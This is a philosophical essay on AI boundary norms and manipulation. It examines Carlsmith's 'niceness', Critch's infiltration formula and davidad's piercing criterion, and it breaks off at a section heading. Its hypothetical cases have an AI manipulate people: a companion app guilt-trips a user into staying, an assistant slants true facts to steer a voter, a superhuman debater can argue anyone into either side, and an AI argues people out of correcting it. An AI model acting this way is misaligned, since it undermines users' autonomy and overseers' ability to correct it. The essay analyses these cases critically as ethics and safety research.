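# Can an AI respect people's boundaries without a theory of manipulation?

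## What a boundary norm asks of an AI, and why persuasion tests it

A boundary norm forbids interfering in what properly belongs to another agent without that agent's consent. The rules against killing, theft, trespass and unwanted touching all have this form. In discussions of advanced AI, the norm offers an alternative to the more demanding aim of building a system that wants what people want. An AI that kept to a boundary norm could have odd or even pointless goals, and people could still live safely beside it, much as neighbours of different religions share a street.

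The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) develops this idea informally in *Being nicer than Clippy*. Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that wants only to make paperclips and takes everything apart for raw material, including people. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses it to illustrate the danger of a powerful system with the wrong goal. Carlsmith objects that this framing conflates two dangers. One is that the AI may kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The other is that it may come to steer the future and use it for something worthless. Giving the AI a more worthwhile goal removes only the second danger. A strict utilitarian who wanted to fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible would, with enough power, still have a reason to recycle human bodies, because they produce pleasure inefficiently. A trait that Carlsmith calls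 niceness protects people from such agents. It means giving other agents' preferences some weight in their own right, even preferences one does not share.

Carlsmith explains niceness by picturing the world divided into spheres, each under the proper control of some agent or group. Legal property is the clearest example, and a person's own body is another. Some preferences are about maintaining these divisions, such as wanting trades to be consensual, while a "meddling preference" is about what someone else does inside their own sphere. He gives the example of neighbours who listen to noise music, watch bad television in a drunken haze, collect stamps, or are Mormon. Anybody who wants to maximise welfare or beauty across the world will find fault with them. A liberal, in the political philosopher's sense, asks whether they are breaking the law or hurting anyone and, if not, leaves them alone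 and hopes for the same in return. Agents can live in peace on these terms without agreeing about what is worth wanting.

Boundaries have exceptions. Parents may not torture a child in their own living room, and atrocities inside a state can justify outsiders in crossing its border. Carlsmith notes that such exceptions often serve to stop another boundary violation inside. He admits that much remains unsettled, including when a thing becomes someone's and how much a government may tax rich paperclip-makers to help poor staple-makers. A commenter on his essay raised the further difficulty of children. Sexual abuse, compulsory schooling and vaccination can all override a child's wishes, and people mostly tell them apart by harm, which is a different concept from a boundary. Judging harm requires some view of what is good for a child.

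### The humans who like paperclips

Carlsmith separates the danger of a wasted future from the danger of violence by imagining a liberal society that includes the humans-who-like-paperclips, a sect that arose in the 1960s. They are kind, cooperative and meticulous about the law, and they spend their money mainly on making paperclips, which they stack in their garages and backyards. So far they are no more of a problem than stamp collectors. Now suppose they are also cleverer, more productive and better coordinated than nearly everyone else. Their work makes the whole society richer and healthier, and every trade they enter is consensual, fully informed and good for both sides. They grow in number, hold a growing share of capital, and gain influence over politics and public opinion "in entirely above-board ways". Within a few decades they will hold more power than all other groups combined.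 Everyone else will keep an ample backyard, but most of the resources of the future will go into paperclips.

Carlsmith thinks this outcome would be a catastrophic waste. It looks to him more like one country racing another to settle empty land than like an invasion, and it does not justify the violence that people may use against an aggressor.

That verdict depends heavily on the stipulation about public opinion. Suppose the sect had won its following by befriending lonely people and making them ashamed to disagree. Nobody would have been injured or lost money without agreeing to it, yet few liberals would call the result a fair competition. The phrase "above-board" excludes such methods, and "fully informed" does the same for the trades. Carlsmith can reasonably stipulate this, since he wants to know what is still objectionable once boundaries are secure, and elsewhere he writes of norms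 against brainwashing. But anyone instructing an AI would have to draw the distinction that the stipulation assumes. One commenter questioned how consensual even the trades could be when they predictably led to an outcome that other groups rejected.

Carlsmith grants that separating peaceful paperclip-makers from sadists and slave-owners takes work and probably requires specific human values as well as the norm. He says he is not offering a "neutral arbiter", and he does not expect most kinds of agent to converge on the norm. He adds that a world could satisfy minimal versions of it and still have lost all love, joy and even consciousness.

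This concession has limited implications. A rule that favors honesty also rests on a value that some possible agents would not share, but an AI could apply the rule without any opinion on what makes a human life go well. The open question is how much the norm must draw on human values when it applies to speech. A few rules of fair dealing might be enough, or the norm might need an account of what people are and what is good for them.

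### Kinds of influence

Philosophers usually explain manipulation by comparing it with related forms of influence, which Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, lists as rational persuasion, coercion and deception. Coercion uses force or threats to change a person's options, as when a robber makes it dangerous to keep one's wallet. Deception is an attempt to make someone believe something false, whether by a lie or by a true remark that the speaker expects the hearer to misread. Rational persuasion influences people through honest reasons and evidence that they can assess.

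Manipulation here means wrongful influence that is neither force or threat nor rational persuasion. Some accounts treat deception as a form of manipulation and others treat it as separate, and philosophers disagree about what the other forms have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative, including guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration, peer pressure, and making people doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on the manipulator's.

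The word "wrongful" matters in that definition because much influence is innocent even though it is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. Cohen gives the examples of smiling at a clerk and dressing well for a job interview. If manipulation included everything outside coercion and rational persuasion, and were always wrong, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, only rational persuasion would be legitimate influence. An AI that used such a definition would have to avoid even a friendly tone.

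Official assessments of AI face the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. It describes rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. The report calls this distinction contentious because researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

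Proposals for where to draw the line differ in what they let the AI consider. Under a procedural, or thin, standard, the AI considers only how it exerts influence, such as whether it is honest, open about its aims, and acting with the person's consent. "Tell no lies, and disclose who is paying" is a procedural rule. A substantive, or thick, standard relies on a view of what is good for people or of what autonomy consists in, where autonomy is a person's capacity to form and act on beliefs and aims that are their own. "Do not play on people's weaknesses" is a substantive rule because an AI needs a view of which dispositions are weaknesses to apply it.

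A boundary norm fits naturally with a procedural test of influence, because the norm was meant to let agents with different values live together. An AI that must decide what is good for people before it speaks to them is already closely concerned with matters inside their boundaries. But a procedural test may allow some influence that nearly everyone would condemn.

### Why the norm has to sort influence

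A boundary norm that covered only people's bodies and goods, and not what an AI says to them, would protect very little. People may give away what is theirs, so an AI that can produce agreement at will can obtain a person's savings, vote or obedience without trespassing. The norm therefore has to cover how the AI gets people to agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely accept the same point about treatment, that manipulation undermines the validity of consent.

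A more direct argument also supports counting the mind as part of a person's sphere. The law already protects the body, and touching people without their consent, except in trivial ways, can lead to a lawsuit for damages or even count as assault. Douglas (2026), in *Protecting Minds*, argues that people have a similar right against interference with their minds, partly by describing cases in which one person influences another's mind in ways that seem wrong.

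But once the boundary includes the mind, almost everything anyone says crosses it. Cohen remarks that influence can be taken to cover all human communication. Even telling a user the time changes what the user believes. If the norm forbade every change of mind without prior consent, an AI could not correct an error or warn of a fire. Asking permission first would not help, because the request also puts an idea in someone's head. A norm that permitted all speech would permit fraud, so a norm that an AI can use has to distinguish between kinds of influence. Douglas and Forsberg (2021) also require such a distinction, because they define a right to mental integrity as a right against "certain kinds of" nonconsensual interference with the mind.

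An AI cannot defend a chosen influence merely by pointing out that it had to exert some influence. Surgeons face the same problem. They have to describe an operation somehow, and some evidence suggests that patients are likelier to choose it when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% fatality rate. A surgeon might conclude that there is nothing wrong with picking the wording that leads to the better choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters this reasoning with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and cannot help bumping into other passengers. He takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Jones is not excused just because some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, the surgeon cannot justify a particular wording just because some wording was necessary, though the analogy does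 not prove that the surgeon manipulates anyone.

Philosophers who defend rights over the mind have proposed ways to separate permissible influence from impermissible influence. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* considers why it is permissible to influence someone's thinking by argument but not by drugging them. It defends a right to form attitudes in light of reasons, which would protect people from mind control and subliminal messages, but also from advertising that gives no reasons. Douglas defends a narrower right, which covers some mental changes produced by processes insensitive to the reasons bearing on them. He counts the conditioning in loot boxes, the randomised rewards in computer games, as one such process. A boundary norm that used either answer would also adopt part of a theory of reasoning.

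It is harder to tell when a sentence violates someone's boundaries than when a shove does. A person's body is off limits unless they allow contact, but people learn a language partly so that others can tell them things, and a user who types a question to an AI has invited some change of belief. A sentence therefore doesn't violate a boundary just by reaching someone's mind. Some researchers have tried to make the boundary clear by defining it formally, in terms of cause and information flow. Without such a definition, a norm for speech has to consider what is said and how it affects the listener.

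Consent also works differently for persuasion than for surgery, because persuasion acts on the same judgement that a person uses to consent. Defining legitimate persuasion as persuasion the target consents to is circular if consent is valid only when nobody has manipulated the target. Consent in advance partly avoids this problem, as when a smoker asks an AI to argue him out of smoking. But he cannot foresee the methods in any detail, and most conversations begin with no such request.

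Approval after the fact is no safer as a guide. The victim of a shove may forgive it, but the shove did not produce the forgiveness. Successful persuasion, however, often leaves people glad to have changed their minds, whether a good teacher or a cult persuaded them. Later approval is therefore weak evidence that the influence was legitimate, since we would also expect it after successful manipulation. Bengio and colleagues write that rationally persuaded people *authentically* endorse their new beliefs, and the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation depends mostly on that word.

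### Four test cases

Four cases put procedural and substantive standards under different kinds of strain.

(a) *An unwelcome but relevant truth.* A woman asks an AI to polish the business plan for a restaurant she is about to put her savings into. The AI notices that the rent is more than the restaurant could plausibly take in, and tells her. She did not ask, she would rather not know, and the news changes what she wants to do. Hardly anyone would say that the AI had wronged her, so a standard that counts this as wrong is too strict.

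(b) *A selection of true facts that favours one side.* A voter asks an AI about a plan to build a tram line. The AI replies with eight true, relevant facts, all in favour of the tram. It knows as many against it and leaves them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that merely choosing which accurate information to present may be manipulative. It gives the example of nutrition labels, which might lead shoppers to give more weight to health and less to taste. Since every answer leaves something out, a standard has to distinguish a slanted selection from an ordinary one.

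(c) *A companion app that uses guilt to stop a user leaving.* A companion app is software that plays the part of a friend or partner. When the user writes that he is going to bed, the app replies that it will be alone all night and that he always does this. Targets of guilt trips often know exactly what the other party wants from them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. Guilt trips are therefore hard to fit into a definition of manipulation as covert influence. The same entry allows that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what the person plans to do is seriously immoral, so whether the app's tactic is wrong may depend on whether the user owes it anything. Companion apps have attracted tens of millions of users, and Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which AI products that developers had optimised for engagement, including some companions, fostered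 psychological dependence.

(d) *An AI that could honestly argue almost anyone into either side of a question.* Such an AI would have a form of superhuman persuasion, the ability to change minds more reliably than any human can. Suppose it argues about whether a country should abolish inheritance. It uses only true premises, says which side it is arguing for, and gives the listener time to check every step. Each step looks like rational persuasion, yet after an hour the listener agrees with the AI, and would have agreed with the opposite conclusion if the AI had argued for that instead.

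In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported experimental evidence that AI systems are often at least as persuasive as non-expert humans. The ability in case (d) goes well beyond that. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay had something close to it in mind when he asked for assurance that an AI doing moral philosophy was reasoning correctly and not "just optimizing to persuade". If the sect of humans-who-like-paperclips could argue this well, they could win every election without a lie or a threat, and it would no longer be clear whether their influence on public opinion was above-board.

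## Boundaries defined by cause and information flow

Several AI safety researchers have tried to define a boundary by physical facts alone, as whatever separates the inside of a living thing from the outside. In *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, the mathematician Andrew Critch (2022) says he wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024) gives the example of a bacterium. Respecting its boundary would probably mean leaving its membrane intact, which an AI could do without knowing what the bacterium prefers. Such a norm would require even less understanding than "tell no lies", because an AI could follow it without having the concept of a lie.

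### A minimum of ethics for the first powerful AI

The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, wants to use such a definition in the Open Agency Architecture, his plan for building powerful AI safely. According to *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he had about £50 million from the UK government to pursue the plan over three years. *boundaries for formalizing an mvp morality* (2023), a post that davidad endorsed, explains the reasoning. "MVP" stands for minimum viable product, the simplest version that does its job. Giving an AI the whole of human ethics looks very hard, so humanity might do better to build a first system that understands only enough ethics to keep people safe, use it to end the period in which AI could wipe them out, and work out the rest later.

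Davidad's deontic sufficiency hypothesis holds that there is a set of human-understandable features of possible futures, most of which would be boundary violations, and that keeping every one near zero makes human survival very likely. He has also imagined an AI "night watchman" whose score depends only on its worst-off citizen, counting both violations of that citizen's boundary and any shortfall in basic resources. Such an AI could not make up for invading one person by guarding everyone else more closely.

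The minimum leaves a lot out. According to an explanation of the plan quoted in *boundaries for formalizing an mvp morality*, the AI could protect people from violence and pandemics but would probably not stop them dying of cancer, which arises inside the boundary.

There are serious arguments for accepting that drawback. A mistake in a list of human values would affect everything the AI did with the list, and a causal definition has fewer parts to get wrong. People with different values can also check it. Critch argues that outside observers can often detect a boundary by counting the bits of information that two things share, whereas they can only infer preferences from behaviour. Davidad, quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), describes defending the boundaries of sentient beings as "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic as 'human values'".

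### Critch's definition and his measure of infiltration

Critch gives the formal definition earlier in the same series of posts, and *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* restates it for readers with less mathematics. It divides the complete state of the world at each moment into four parts:

- V, the interior, which Critch calls the viscera. For a person this includes thoughts as well as organs.
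- P, the passive boundary, meaning the features of the boundary that the environment mainly controls. These are the person's perceptions.
- A, the active boundary, meaning the features that the interior mainly controls. These are the person's actions.
- E, the environment, which is everything else.

In the ideal case, the environment affects the interior only through P, and the interior affects the environment only through A. Together, P and A then form what statisticians call a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates two others in this way. Someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. Real boundaries leak, so Critch requires the separation to hold only approximately. He also requires the boundary and interior together to make decisions that keep the whole arrangement going, which rules out a sealed jar but not a living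 cell.

Infiltration measures how much leaks inward:

Infil(φ) := Aggₜ≥₀ Mut((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ))

Mut(X; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. Here X is what the person will think and do at the next moment, Y is the present state of the environment, and Z is the person's present thoughts, actions and perceptions. Infiltration at a given step is therefore zero if an observer who knew all about the person, including what was reaching their senses, could not predict them any better by also looking at the environment. φ is a probability distribution over possible histories of the world, which defines the uncertainty being measured. Agg combines the steps into one number, for instance by taking their average or maximum.

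A matching quantity, exfiltration, measures information that leaves the interior other than through actions. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* equates low exfiltration with privacy and the absence of mind-reading.

### A one-bit message

A one-word conversation shows what the formula implies for speech. A speaker tosses a fair coin to choose a word M, either "yes" or "no", and says it to a listener who believes whatever she hears. At time 0, M exists only in the environment. At time 1, it has reached the listener's ears, so P₁ = M. At time 2, she believes it, so V₂ = M. Her actions have not changed yet and can be ignored.

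Between times 0 and 1 her interior does not depend on M at all, so infiltration is zero. For the next step, the formula compares two amounts of uncertainty, written H and measured in bits:

Mut(V₂; E₁ | V₁, A₁, P₁) = H(V₂ | V₁, A₁, P₁) − H(V₂ | V₁, A₁, P₁, E₁) = 0 − 0 = 0

Both terms are zero because P₁ already determines what the listener will believe, so knowing the environment as well cannot reduce the uncertainty any further. Without conditioning, the message and the belief share one bit of information, the most that a yes-or-no belief can hold. The measured infiltration is therefore zero even though the speaker has completely determined what the listener thinks.

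The result is the same whether the speaker is honest or lying. Let F be the true answer to some question. An honest speaker sends M = F and a liar sends the opposite. The two cases differ in how the message relates to the facts, which are in E, but in both, the listener's next state depends only on what she hears. If she is less credulous and believes the message nine times in ten, with chance events in her brain deciding when, each of the two terms rises to about 0.47 bits and their difference is still zero. The same reasoning covers a message of any length. Whenever the environment reaches the interior only through perception, knowing the environment doesn't improve a prediction that already takes perception into account.

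Suppose that a device in the listener's brain writes M directly into her beliefs and she perceives nothing. Her thoughts and perceptions at time 1 contain no information about M, so the first term is one bit. The environment, which contains the device's instructions, determines M, so the second term is zero and infiltration at this step is one bit. The formula therefore separates some forms of mind control from conversation, but the result depends on φ. If the device writes "yes" in every history in φ, there is no uncertainty to remove, and infiltration falls to zero even though the device still controls her.

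*Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* proposes that low infiltration indicates an unpierced membrane, and also that people whose mental boundary is intact are not manipulated. The one-bit message shows that both claims cannot hold under this measure. Measuring exfiltration as well does not solve the problem. A manipulator can learn a person's weak points from what they type and click, which leaves through A, and use them in messages that enter through P, while both measures stay at zero.

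### Davidad's criterion: piercing as prediction error

Infiltration can be zero even for physical attacks. A bullet passes through the skin on its way in, so if P includes the full state of the skin and the time steps are short enough, the bullet shows up in P before it changes anything inside. Yet the bullet clearly ruins any simple account of how the person perceives, decides and acts. Critch's definition allows for this, since he also asks how well a decision rule continues to fit, where the rule predicts a system's next thoughts and actions from its current thoughts, actions and perceptions.

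Davidad defines "piercing" a boundary in terms of prediction error, in a reply to a reader of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* who had asked what the term means. He treats a boundary as part of a simplified causal model of the world, in which the outside affects a person only through the usual channels. He compares this model with the best model that has the same parts but allows causal arrows to cross the boundary anywhere. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the simplified model's error, relative to the other model's, larger than it would have been without the action.

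For example, if somebody puts a sedative in a person's coffee, the simplified model predicts a normal afternoon. The rival model has an arrow from the contents of the cup to the brain, so it predicts that the person will fall asleep. The two predictions differ only because somebody added the sedative, so adding it pierced the boundary. The counterfactual here concerns a model's accuracy, whereas other proposals compare a person's opinions with the silent baseline, which is what the person would have believed if the AI had said nothing.

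In reply to the reader's question about seven particular actions, Davidad says that speaking to someone and distracting them probably does not pierce their boundary. He sees no fundamental difference between sound and touch, and looks instead at whether an influence uses the usual flow of information through the senses. A sound would pierce the boundary if it damaged the hearer or fell outside the range of conditions in which the model of a person holds. He includes in the second case certain superstimuli, which are artificial stimuli much stronger than those people normally encounter.

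He thinks enclosing somebody's house in concrete while they are inside probably counts as piercing, because the model predicts that people can walk to the next street. If they were already prisoners, more concrete would cause no additional error. He thinks destroying all of a person's food sources would almost surely not count, so the AI would also need a few positive goals, such as providing food and clean water.

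Davidad's answers about trade bear more directly on manipulation. Suppose a trader offers someone a bad deal, knowing the person will accept because of an advertisement they have just seen. Davidad says this is definitely not a violation, since the trader exploits existing tendencies and has not corrupted them. If the trader also shows the advertisement, Davidad's answer is "maybe". An advertisement that works in familiar ways fits the model of normal human interaction and causes no extra error, while an unprecedented superstimulus would violate the boundary.

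Davidad is not satisfied with this answer. He remarks that familiar advertising is already pretty bad and calls the case "a weak point" of the concept. He thinks preventing psychological harm, including superpersuasion, will take additional criteria. He suggests either forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from sending people any messages or adding a test for deception. Such a test would have to model mental states as beliefs about the world, which he admits is not entirely accurate scientifically.

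This weakness extends beyond advertising, because prediction error picks out unusual influence and most manipulation is ordinary. Flattery and guilt trips work because people respond to them predictably, so a good model of people already includes those responses. As with the prisoner, once an app has made a user dependent on it, further pressure on that dependence may add no prediction error, because the model now predicts that the user will give in.

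Somebody must also decide which conditions count as normal. A comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* raises the same difficulty about poisons. People breathe carbon dioxide on one another all the time and serve one another alcohol in varying amounts, with no obvious dose at which a boundary violation begins.

### Viruses, nutrients and changeable preferences

Even for a cell, which has a literal membrane, it can be hard to say what counts as a violation. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* points out that viruses generally do not break through the membrane. The cell lets them in, as it lets in nutrients. The commenter cannot say how the two cases differ without referring to preferences, which the definition was supposed to avoid. Manipulative speech likewise enters through the same channel as useful information, and it takes effect through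 the listener's own habits of interpretation.

Critch could best reply by appealing to his requirement that a living system keep itself going. A virus that bursts a cell ends the cell's decision-making, while sugar sustains it. This distinguishes the two without appealing to preferences, though it treats survival as what matters. But the requirement gives the wrong results for speech. It would count a message that persuaded someone to starve as a boundary violation, but not one that persuaded them to spend their savings on a worthless watch. It might also count an honest appeal for volunteers to join a dangerous rescue as a violation.

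Critch also considers boundaries that open willingly. He says that two single-celled organisms exchanging DNA don't violate each other if each one's decision rule keeps operating and itself decides to open the boundary. But a decision rule in his sense describes what a system does, whether or not it decides well. A cell's rule may be to admit anything that fits a certain receptor, and a lonely person's may be to stay whenever somebody sounds hurt. A virus can then enter the cell, and a guilt trip can keep the person from leaving, because the rule itself opens the boundary.

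Human consent raises the same problem. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad notes that an overzealous boundary-protector would stop a surgeon's knife even when the patient had agreed to the operation. He hopes Critch can formalise "boundary protocols" for such cases, and says he does not see how to fill in the mathematical details himself. A protocol for conversation would also have to detect when manipulation had made the listener's agreement invalid.

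Critch calls letting someone else change one's preferences a profound kind of vulnerability and a form of boundary opening. Beliefs have rules for when they should change, such as Bayes' theorem, which specifies how far a piece of evidence should shift a probability. If preferences had similar rules, people could ask an AI to respect those rules. Critch asks where such rules could come from, other than from our preferences about which rules to have. An AI that had already influenced those preferences would also have influenced the standard for judging its influence.

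He doesn't conclude that people should keep their preferences fixed. Preferences tend to drift towards those of the people nearby, and he thinks this helps societies hold together. He compares it to how cells in an embryo open junctions to their neighbours, which lets them build a body together. He hopes that an abstract account of when those junctions open and close might show when people should let outside influence in. This is a direction for research and doesn't yet establish what an AI may say.

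Critch does state a rule about influence, but it goes beyond his formula. He says that a corrigible AI, one that lets its makers correct it, must not interfere too much with a person's thinking about whether to correct it. In particular, it must not tamper with the person's perceptions, actions or thoughts in a way that "diminishes the human's autonomy". A misleading argument against correcting the AI would presumably break this rule. Its infiltration would still be zero, so the prohibition has to come from the idea of autonomy, which the formula does not define.

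One could keep the formula and move the boundary further in, so that P contains only the reasons a person has consciously considered and the boundary separates these from the person's beliefs and choices. A hurt tone of voice that changed a decision without being one of those reasons would now count as infiltration, while an argument the person had thought through would not. The mathematics works equally well with this division, but drawing it requires knowing which mental processes count as considering a reason and which bypass it, and that takes a theory of rational agency. Douglas's proposed right against mental changes produced by processes insensitive to reasons depends on much the same distinction.

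Another commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* suspects that every definition of a membrane will either leave easy ways to harm the agent without piercing it or protect so much that people must constantly pierce one another's membranes. Implied consent, rather than the membrane, would then have to determine which crossings were acceptable. As another participant objected, the commenter doesn't prove this for every possible definition. But both problems have already appeared for speech, because manipulation can pass through a boundary at the senses without piercing it, and ordinary conversation crosses a boundary around everything a person thinks or feels.

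### Verdicts on the four cases

Both tests allow an AI to give the restaurant owner the unwelcome news about her rent. She reads it on a screen, so infiltration is zero, and a simplified model of people already predicts that bad news will change their plans. This is an advantage over a norm that forbids every uninvited change of mind.

The voter who receives eight facts in favour of the tram is no better protected than she is. The facts against it remain in the environment and never reach his senses, and the formula has no term for what he ought to have heard. One-sided advocacy is also too common to cause much prediction error. Both tests permit the slanted answer for the same reason they permit the honest warning.

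Infiltration is zero for the companion app as well. Davidad's criterion gives a less certain result, because the app resembles both of his traders. If the user already tends to stay when someone sounds hurt, the app is exploiting a habit it did not create, which davidad says is definitely not a violation. If the app produced the habit over months of nightly conversations, the case seems closer to showing an advertisement, which he says is "maybe" a violation. Even then, guilt is so common between friends and partners that it may well count as normal under the model. The app would violate the boundary only if its constant availability or skill took it outside the normal range, and the objection would not be to the appeal to guilt itself.

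Prediction error is most useful for the AI that can argue either side of the inheritance question. All its sentences reach the listener through the senses, so infiltration is again zero. But suppose that a model of ordinary debate gives a listener a 10% chance of changing sides after an hour, and that this AI succeeds 95% of the time. The rival model, with a direct arrow from the AI's chosen conclusion to the listener's opinion, predicts the outcome much better, by an average of about 2.9 bits per listener. By davidad's criterion, the AI has probably pierced the boundary, even though it told no lies and hid nothing.

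This fits the suspicion that something is wrong in the case, but the criterion measures only how reliably the AI succeeds. The same 2.9 bits would appear if the AI used its skill only to correct factual errors that people had been stubborn about. The gap would also shrink as such systems became common. If researchers refitted their model to a population used to superhuman debaters, they would expect people to change sides on demand, and the same hour of argument would count as normal.

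## Rules about procedure: honesty, consent and the route of influence

Critch's measure gives a lie and an honest answer the same score because both reach the listener through her senses. A procedural standard can distinguish them because it has rules about honesty, openness and consent.

### Carlsmith's norms against brainwashing

Carlsmith discusses rules of this kind in *On the abolition of man*, a later essay in the same series as *Being nicer than Clippy*. The title comes from a book by the Christian writer C. S. Lewis, who believed in an objective moral law that he called the Tao. Lewis feared that some future generation would stop believing in this law just as science gave it the power to choose its descendants' values. He compares a father who sincerely teaches his son that it is noble to die for one's country to a grown bird teaching a young one to fly. If the father teaches this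 only because the belief is useful, Lewis compares him instead to a poultry-keeper, who shapes his birds for purposes they know nothing about.

Carlsmith doubts that objective moral truths exist, but he thinks Lewis raises a real problem for people who share that doubt. If two people have no moral truth to discover together, then changing someone's basic values by argument can look like another way of altering their brain to suit oneself. The problem arises when someone persuades a paperclip-maximiser to value happiness, but not when they help it work out how to make more paperclips.

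Carlsmith answers that many ordinary norms still apply. He offers no systematic account, but he says it matters whether people actively consent to an interaction that may change their values, whether they understand what they are getting into, and whether they are free to decline. How the influence works matters too. He is happy for other agents to use thought experiments to win him over to their moral views, but he would strongly object if they tried to do it by gradient descent on his brain. Gradient descent is the usual method of training a neural network, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the network's internal connections to reduce its errors. Both methods would physically change his brain, but he doubts that this makes them equivalent.

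He also argues that these norms hold whether or not there are objective moral truths. Even if some group knew such truths, it would have no right to pin everyone down and edit their neurons until they held the true values, just as Christians need not endorse inquisitions. Someone who doesn't believe in such truths can condemn the same act. People who disagree about what makes anything right can therefore share a rule against brainwashing, and an AI developer could adopt that rule without settling the dispute.

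Carlsmith makes an exception for attackers. In his example, you see a Nazi about to kill five children, and you have no bullets, only a dart with a drug that would permanently make him kind and disloyal to Hitler. The Nazi would not consent to the change, even on reflection. Carlsmith thinks it is permissible to fire the dart, since it would be permissible to shoot the man dead. The dart is justified because the Nazi's values are leading him to commit murder, not merely because they differ from ours. Carlsmith would judge the dart very differently if the target were a law-abiding woman who stacked paperclips in her backyard.

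This exception fits a boundary norm because it applies only to someone who is violating another person's boundary. An AI would have to interpret it narrowly. Most political opinions could harm somebody if enough voters acted on them, so an AI that counted such votes as violations could justify reprogramming much of the electorate.

The norm about route may depend on the others. In a footnote, Carlsmith suggests that it might reduce to consent, together with an expectation that he would endorse the change by his present values. A smoker might gladly let a doctor edit away his craving for nicotine if he knew exactly what the procedure did. If nothing is wrong with that, direct editing is objectionable mainly when the person has not agreed to it. But the route still affects how much agreement someone needs in advance. A stranger may put a thought experiment to someone without asking because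 the hearer can reject it at any step, which isn't possible with an edit to the neurons.

### Why not let the wiser party decide?

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, gives a reason to confine a very capable AI to rules of fair dealing, even though it might judge a person's interests better than the person does. He argues that the proper role of each person's reason is to govern that person's own life, so even someone with demonstrably superior powers of reasoning has no right to rule another person's thoughts. Without a principle like this, every improvement in AI would transfer more decisions from people to machines.

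Breakey also points out that people tend to overrate their own rationality and the truth of their beliefs, so those who plan to steer other people for those people's own good are likely to be too confident that the steering is justified. An AI may not share these biases, but if it steered millions of people by one mistaken view of the good and concealed the evidence against that view, few of them would be able to notice. Under a procedural rule, the AI could still pass on its mistakes, but it would have to state them openly as claims that people could check and reject.

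Procedural rules are also easier to apply. An AI can check a sentence against what it believes, or check the facts it gave a user against the longer list it chose them from. It would have much more trouble telling whether a conversation had made someone's life better. A proceduralist might therefore give an AI three rules: say nothing false, get consent, and use only influence that would still work if the person knew about it.

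### Say nothing false

An AI can follow the first rule and still decide what a voter will think about the tram line. Suppose it knows 20 true facts that bear on whether the line would be worth its cost, ten in favour and ten against. Each favourable fact is twice as likely to turn up if the tram is worthwhile as if it is not (a likelihood ratio of 2), so it doubles the odds that the tram is worthwhile. Each unfavourable fact is half as likely, so it halves them. Assume also that the facts are independent given whether the tram is worthwhile, so their effects multiply. The voter starts at even odds and trusts the AI.

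If the AI shows him five favourable facts, his odds become

1 × 2⁵ = 32,

or 32 to 1 in favour of the tram, a probability of about 97%. If it shows him all 20, they become

1 × 2¹⁰ × (½)¹⁰ = 1,

and he stays where he started. By choosing five unfavourable facts, the AI could have brought him down to about 3%. It can produce near certainty in either direction without a false word.

The voter's mistake was to treat the five facts as if the AI had picked them at random. Suppose he knows that it looked into 20 questions about the tram and would report five favourable answers if it could find five. Each answer has a two-thirds chance of being favourable if the tram is worthwhile and a one-third chance if it is not, which again gives a likelihood ratio of 2. With 20 answers to choose from, the AI is almost certain to find five favourable ones if the tram is worthwhile, but it also has about an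 85% chance if the tram is not. Hearing five favourable facts should therefore multiply his odds by only about 1.18 (1/0.85), which raises his probability that the tram is worthwhile from 50% to 54%.

Knowing this keeps him from being overconfident, but it does not give him the missing facts. If 15 of the 20 answers had been favourable, the full list would have justified odds of 1,024 to 1 for the tram; if only five had been, it would have justified the same odds against. In either case, an informed voter who heard the same five facts would end at 54%, having avoided deception by ignoring most of what the AI told him.

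A stricter honesty rule would forbid misleading people as well as lying to them. It would bar an AI from trying to make anyone more confident in a conclusion than it thinks the evidence supports. An AI that knows all 20 facts and considers the question evenly balanced would therefore not be allowed to give the five-fact answer. The rule is still procedural, because it depends on the AI's view of the evidence and not on any view about what is good for the voter.

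But an AI that sincerely favoured the tram could follow even this stricter rule and still leave out facts that it expected to mislead him. Breakey describes a similar case, in which Anna defends a pro-choice position on abortion to Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that he would probably count against her view. She thinks that would be a mistake, so she deliberately doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation". Anna believes her conclusion and gives Bob real reasons for it, but she has decided for him what he may consider. Bob may also abandon his new belief, and stop trusting Anna, when he learns what she left out.

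For Breakey, the charge depends on what the listener can expect. Jurors know that rules of evidence keep some information from them, and customers know that a salesperson will praise the product. A speaker may leave out what the listener already knows and, when time is short, concentrate on the points she finds most telling. But expectations can conflict. Someone buying a car from a best friend who is a salesperson may assume that friendship comes before salesmanship.

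A voter who asks an AI assistant a neutral question about the tram has a similar reason to expect a frank answer, so the one-sided reply wrongs him. If he had asked for a speech in favour of the tram, the same facts would have been fine. The AI can tell these cases apart by considering what he asked for and what he would expect, without asking whether trams are good for him.

### Consent to an influence on consent

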